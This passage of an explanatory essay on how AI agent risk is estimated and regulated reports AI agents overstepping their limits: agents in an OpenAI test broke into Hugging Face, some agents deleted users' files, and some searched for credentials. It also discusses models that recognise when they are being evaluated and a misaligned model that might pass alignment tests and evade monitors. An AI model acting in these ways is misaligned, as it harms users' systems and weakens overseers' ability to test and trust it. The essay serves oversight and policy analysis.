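A more serious incident happened in July 2026, when agents running Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and said that the models lacked the safeguards it uses in its public products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. The test was itself a deployment, because the agents could affect systems outside it, but it apparently didn't get the assessment that a public release would. Assessors usually treat testing as a safe stage, where failures provide evidence without harming anyone. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its most capable models, begun monitoring all their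 tool use, and required them to pass alignment tests before employees can use them.

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. It had Astra and Sol continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sol's "low" rate was about one flag in 740 tasks.

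If those rates applied to the server agent's 20,000 tasks a year, the company could expect about 27 such flags a year with Sol and 13 with Astra. Only some would involve deletions. The true numbers could be higher, because the simulation regenerated only the last turn of each session and an agent can misbehave earlier. The rates may also not apply to the company, because its maintenance work differs from the work of OpenAI's engineers.

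Part of the improvement could be due to evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is reassuring, although a model may detect a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

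OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files to provoke mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written rules about when the agent must stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

| Share of tests with a harmful outcome | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
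| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For destructive actions, giving Sol the policy worked as well as replacing it with Astra. This suggests that OpenAI could have made Sol safer without waiting for a better model. But the tests involved browsers and office software, so they don't show that the earlier cautionary instructions would have prevented anyone from losing their home directory.

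Reports of damage have continued. In a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, for more than $10,000 in losses. Nobody has confirmed this account, and Astra's test results are at best indirect evidence about GPT-6 Sol.

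## What laws and developers' own rules require

Laws written for AI rarely require a company to estimate how often its agent will make mistakes such as deleting the wrong files. Most of them cover either sensitive uses, such as hiring, or catastrophes that could kill dozens of people. When they do require an estimate, they generally let the company choose the method.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

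The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore be high-risk. The server agent probably wouldn't be, unless it helped keep critical infrastructure safe. If it handled Europeans' personal data, though, the EU's data protection law would apply, and Gasiola and colleagues note that this law also refers to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights.

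Article 9 of the AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system has to do, and it closely resembles the cycle of assessment that safety engineers use:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. Add any risks that come to light through monitoring after release.
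4. Adopt safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

"Misuse" here includes unintended uses that result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other AI systems, even without bad intent. A provider would therefore have reason to consider that an engineer might approve requests without reading them, or that a second agent might delete backups.

The Act also ranks safeguards. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give users information and training. A provider therefore can't rely on telling users to supervise an agent when a technical fix was feasible.

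Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. This is the closest the article comes to a numerical limit, but the Act doesn't say what probability of harm is acceptable.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay was meant to give policymakers time to write standards, tools and guidelines. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

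A provider can avoid most of these duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, even if the system's use is on the list. The Act gives some conditions for reaching that conclusion but no general test. A rough first estimate can therefore determine whether the provider ever has to make a careful one, and the provider has a financial interest in finding that the risk is low.

### How should probability and severity be combined?

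Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in any of the documents they examined, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They consider three ways to read the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk.

The simplest is expected harm, the sum of each harm's probability times its severity. They reject this as a full account because the Act bans some uses of AI regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. For example, it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. A very severe but improbable harm could also have a low expected value and go unregulated.

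A "balancing analysis" weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and regulators. The regulator then chooses the lowest risk class that keeps the balanced risk at an acceptable level. This would explain why the Act generally bans software that infers employees' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

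In a "severity-first" approach, assessors judge severity first and estimate probability only for harms that are severe enough. This saves work because probability is often harder to estimate. Gasiola and colleagues propose combining this approach with the balancing analysis, and argue that the Act already implies both.

Their proposal fits the Act's bans well, but it could miss harms that are small for each person but very common. Suppose a billing agent overcharges five million customers by €5 each. A regulator that judged severity by the effect on one customer would stop at the first stage and never count the €25 million total. Gasiola and colleagues warn that small harms can add up, as when social media posts each slightly affect a user's mental health. A severity-first rule would have to count accumulated harm as well as the harm from each event.

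Severity is also hard to measure when the harm is to a right. The Commission has said that effects on fundamental rights can't be quantified, at least not in money. Yet an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, using past court decisions about which right outweighed which. A ranking is enough for the severity-first stage, which needs only a cut-off. But the balancing analysis requires calculating expected risk, and multiplying ranks by probabilities can put hazards in the wrong order. Gasiola and colleagues also don't settle what level of risk is acceptable.

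### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The amendment didn't delay these duties, according to the National Law Review, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

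Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm and compares the result with criteria it set beforehand, including a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not go ahead with the model as it stands.

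This is one of the few official texts that explicitly requires both an estimate and a decision based on it. But the estimate can take almost any form, including a single word such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. If one developer reported a 2% to 5% chance of a stated loss and another reported "moderate", an outsider couldn't tell which model was more dangerous.

### American laws and commitments

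California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. The main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally.

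The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

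SB 53 therefore defines the severity of harm for a risk threshold but sets no maximum probability. A developer whose framework accepted a 5% yearly chance of harm that severe could comply as long as it published the required information and followed its own rules.

The single-incident condition excludes harm spread over many users. In the invented example for GPT-5.6 Sol, about ten people a week each lost files worth $10,000. Those losses total over $5 million a year, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. Even an accidental deletion that cost $1 billion would count only if it was also of a listed kind.

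New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The governor and legislature later agreed to drop that ban and bring the law closer to California's. Developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the state hasn't set a level of risk above which they can't release a model.

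At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

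### Guidance for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also defines risk by probability and consequences in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework is voluntary and explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It covers AI systems in general, but in early 2026 NIST began a separate initiative on standards for agents that emphasises security and helping agents work together.

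The framework from Singapore's IMDA, also voluntary, goes further for agents. It recommends assessing an agent's risks before deployment and choosing its uses and permissions to match. Severity depends partly on whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends partly on how much freedom the agent has and how complex its tasks are. The company with the server agent would find this list more useful than SB 53 because the list covers ordinary accidents, but the company would still need its own tests or past records to turn the list into an estimate.

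### What developers have promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI evaluated the safety frameworks of the twelve AI companies that had published one at the time. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups. The table also gives the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

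| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A company that copied all its competitors' best ideas would do best on governance, perhaps because companies can borrow management practices from other industries. It would do worst on analysis, where its method for estimating risk would still be weak.

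None of the 12 frameworks combines probability and severity to state how much risk the company will accept. A few define severity in numbers but, like SB 53, give no probability. For deliberate misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Measurable capability thresholds were rare, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for them. OpenAI had one of the clearer ones, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if, for several months, it helped produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum failure rate.

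Two other gaps matter particularly for unintended harm. Every company scored 10% or less for having a process to discover unlisted kinds of risk, and nine scored 10% or less for looking for new risks after release. A framework limited to weapons and cyberattacks gives a developer no reason to check whether an agent deletes home directories.

Commitments to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate were also weak, and the best four companies scored 50% on them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also allowed them to take competitors' practices into account. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If several developers reasoned this way, the total risk could keep growing even though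 each added only a little.

These scores are a better guide to what companies have promised than to what they do. OpenAI's deployment simulations, for instance, are much more quantitative than its score for analysis suggests. Scores can also overstate what a company does, since xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. The evaluators aren't entirely independent either. One of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the method behind the criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

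SB 53 could make developers' frameworks more credible, because a developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own. It could also make them vaguer, because a developer can more easily dispute a violation if it promised "appropriate" safeguards than if it promised fewer than one wrongful deletion in a million tasks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what legally counts as a violation.

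Developers also change their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticised Anthropic for dropping promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was low enough, and for writing a separate, weaker "compliance" framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable while assessment methods are still changing, but the purpose of fixing a threshold in advance is to make it hard to move when a valuable product is about to cross it.

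### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on catastrophic risk from its models. In the report published on 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

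Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, and their headings express likelihood in words. Among other things, Anthropic argues that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities
- known forms of misalignment have a low expected harm
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely
- if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe
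- its list of threats is sufficient

This argument has the same structure as an event tree, in which a hidden fault must exist and then get past the safeguards. It also has the same weakness, because the steps can share a cause. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If so, a misaligned model would be better at both passing alignment tests and evading monitors, which would weaken two parts of the argument at once. Anthropic also lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation, and this could affect several of the claims in the same way.

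The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review may identify gaps in the reasoning, but if Claude were misaligned, its assessment of its own alignment would be unreliable.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

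The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. If safeguards keep the risk low, Anthropic can test whether they will still work on its next model. But when the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, the rating may not hold for a more capable model, and Anthropic can learn little from it about which safeguards to add.

METR described this review as relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

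In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. No developer has that evidence before a model's first release, which is another reason to release it gradually.

### Who should make the estimate?

Developers are best placed to make the estimate because they hold the data. OpenAI's deployment simulations were more accurate with its own recent conversations than with public ones. Developers also know how they trained a model, can test it before anyone else has access, and can change it if a test goes badly. An outside group would need similar access to estimate as well.

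Some of that information is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason if speeding up competitors would increase the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't judge how much each reason mattered.

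The main argument for outside review is that developers have an interest in a low estimate. METR's reviews suggest that a second opinion makes a difference, though not always to the overall rating. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement over the threshold has practical consequences even if the current risk is low.

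Outsiders can also check whether safeguards are on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors. A risk estimate that assumed the filters were always running would have been too low, even if someone had carefully measured how well they worked. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse, which is evidence that a developer can report bad news without an outsider forcing it to.

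Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

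Since then, Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and it can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. That answers part of the criticism, but six people can't check everything a large developer does, and Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted at least some scrutiny by joining Anthropic in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

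More fundamentally, auditors need a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Auditors would then have to rely on their own judgement, which the public couldn't check either. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence so that more people can help interpret it. Publishing it would also help with the American accord, whose auditors might otherwise confirm only that a company had followed its own procedures.

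It seems best for developers to produce the estimates, for outsiders with full access to check them, and for both to publish as much of the evidence as they safely can. Most of the secrecy about everyday accidents seems unnecessary. A developer could publish how many wrongful deletions its agent made per million tasks, for each kind of task and set of safeguards, without revealing how it trained the model. A company deciding whether to give the agent access to its servers would learn more from those figures than from a risk rating of "low".
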